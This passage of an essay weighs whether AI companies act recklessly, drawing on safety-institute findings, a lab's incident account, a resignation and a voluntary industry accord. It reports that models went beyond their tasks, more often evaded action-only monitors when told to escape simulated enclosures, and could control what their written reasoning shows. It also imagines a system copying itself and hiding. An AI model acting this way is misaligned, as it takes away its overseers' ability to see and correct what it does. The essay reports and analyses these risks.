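The same record also shows basic mistakes, such as accidentally connecting a hacking test to the internet, which looks like ordinary negligence. The damage was limited because these models were not capable of much worse. If a system had been able to copy itself and hide, finding out seven months later would have been far too late. None of this shows an intent to kill, and Anthropic's account suggests that the models mostly went too far in order to finish a task.

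### Losing sight of what the systems are doing

One way to supervise an AI system is to have another AI check its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Newer systems solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

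This is serious for the driver who promises to slow down in time, because his speedometer is becoming less reliable as he accelerates. Companies that rely on reading their systems' reasoning have now been publicly warned that the method is getting worse. If a company makes no other arrangements, it can't plausibly say later that the method's failure was a surprise. UK AISI had already said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

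Developers could take more care by letting outsiders test their systems. The Financial Times reported, according to Nairobi Law Monthly, that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. If this is true, it counts against the company, unless it had a good reason. In October, however, Anthropic published its account of the nine runs alongside an independent report from the institute.

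### A resignation and some promises

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). Robinson was in a good position to know, but he is one person, and a company with an unhappy culture can still run good tests. OpenAI could support its reply by naming the releases it has delayed and saying what it found in the extra time. Christiano's appointment is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, because he now has a say in the company's decisions and has not played down the danger.

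Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be hired before there are agreed standards to apply.

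An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it said it would, and could well have caught a test environment with an open internet connection. But no auditor can certify that a superintelligence is safe while nobody knows how to make one safe. The promises will be good evidence of care if auditors can examine systems before release and companies delay releases because of what they find. If a company signs the accord and then changes nothing, its signature will only help show that it knew precautions were necessary.

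### What would prove or disprove recklessness

Suppose an investigator could read all of a laboratory's files. The most damaging discovery would be that its leaders had put the chance of catastrophe from their next system at 1 per cent or more, and had rejected their staff's proposal for two months of further tests because of a launch date. They would have knowingly accepted a grave risk that a short delay could have reduced. It would be almost as damaging to find that they had stopped asking for estimates because they disliked the answers.

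The charge would fail if the files showed that the system could not have done serious harm even if it had escaped, and that hostile outside experts had tried hard to prove otherwise. It would also fail if the leaders had taken every useful precaution and had good reason to think that waiting longer would not make anyone safer. They would not have to prove that the risk was zero, but it would not be enough to show that they had good intentions, employed many safety researchers or doubted the 5 per cent figure from a survey.

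On the public evidence, the charge does not hold for the release of today's models, at least for extinction risk. The case is much stronger against a company that builds superintelligence under present conditions. Its own experts would have told it that the danger is large and that they have no adequate plan, and government testers would have warned it that supervision is getting harder.

Such a company would have to rely mainly on the claim that it cannot stop alone. Russell gave this claim some support in a February 2026 interview. NDTV reported that he believes the head of each main AI company wants to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", and that he blamed governments for letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Several of these companies have asked for regulation or a global pause, which supports the claim if they meant it.
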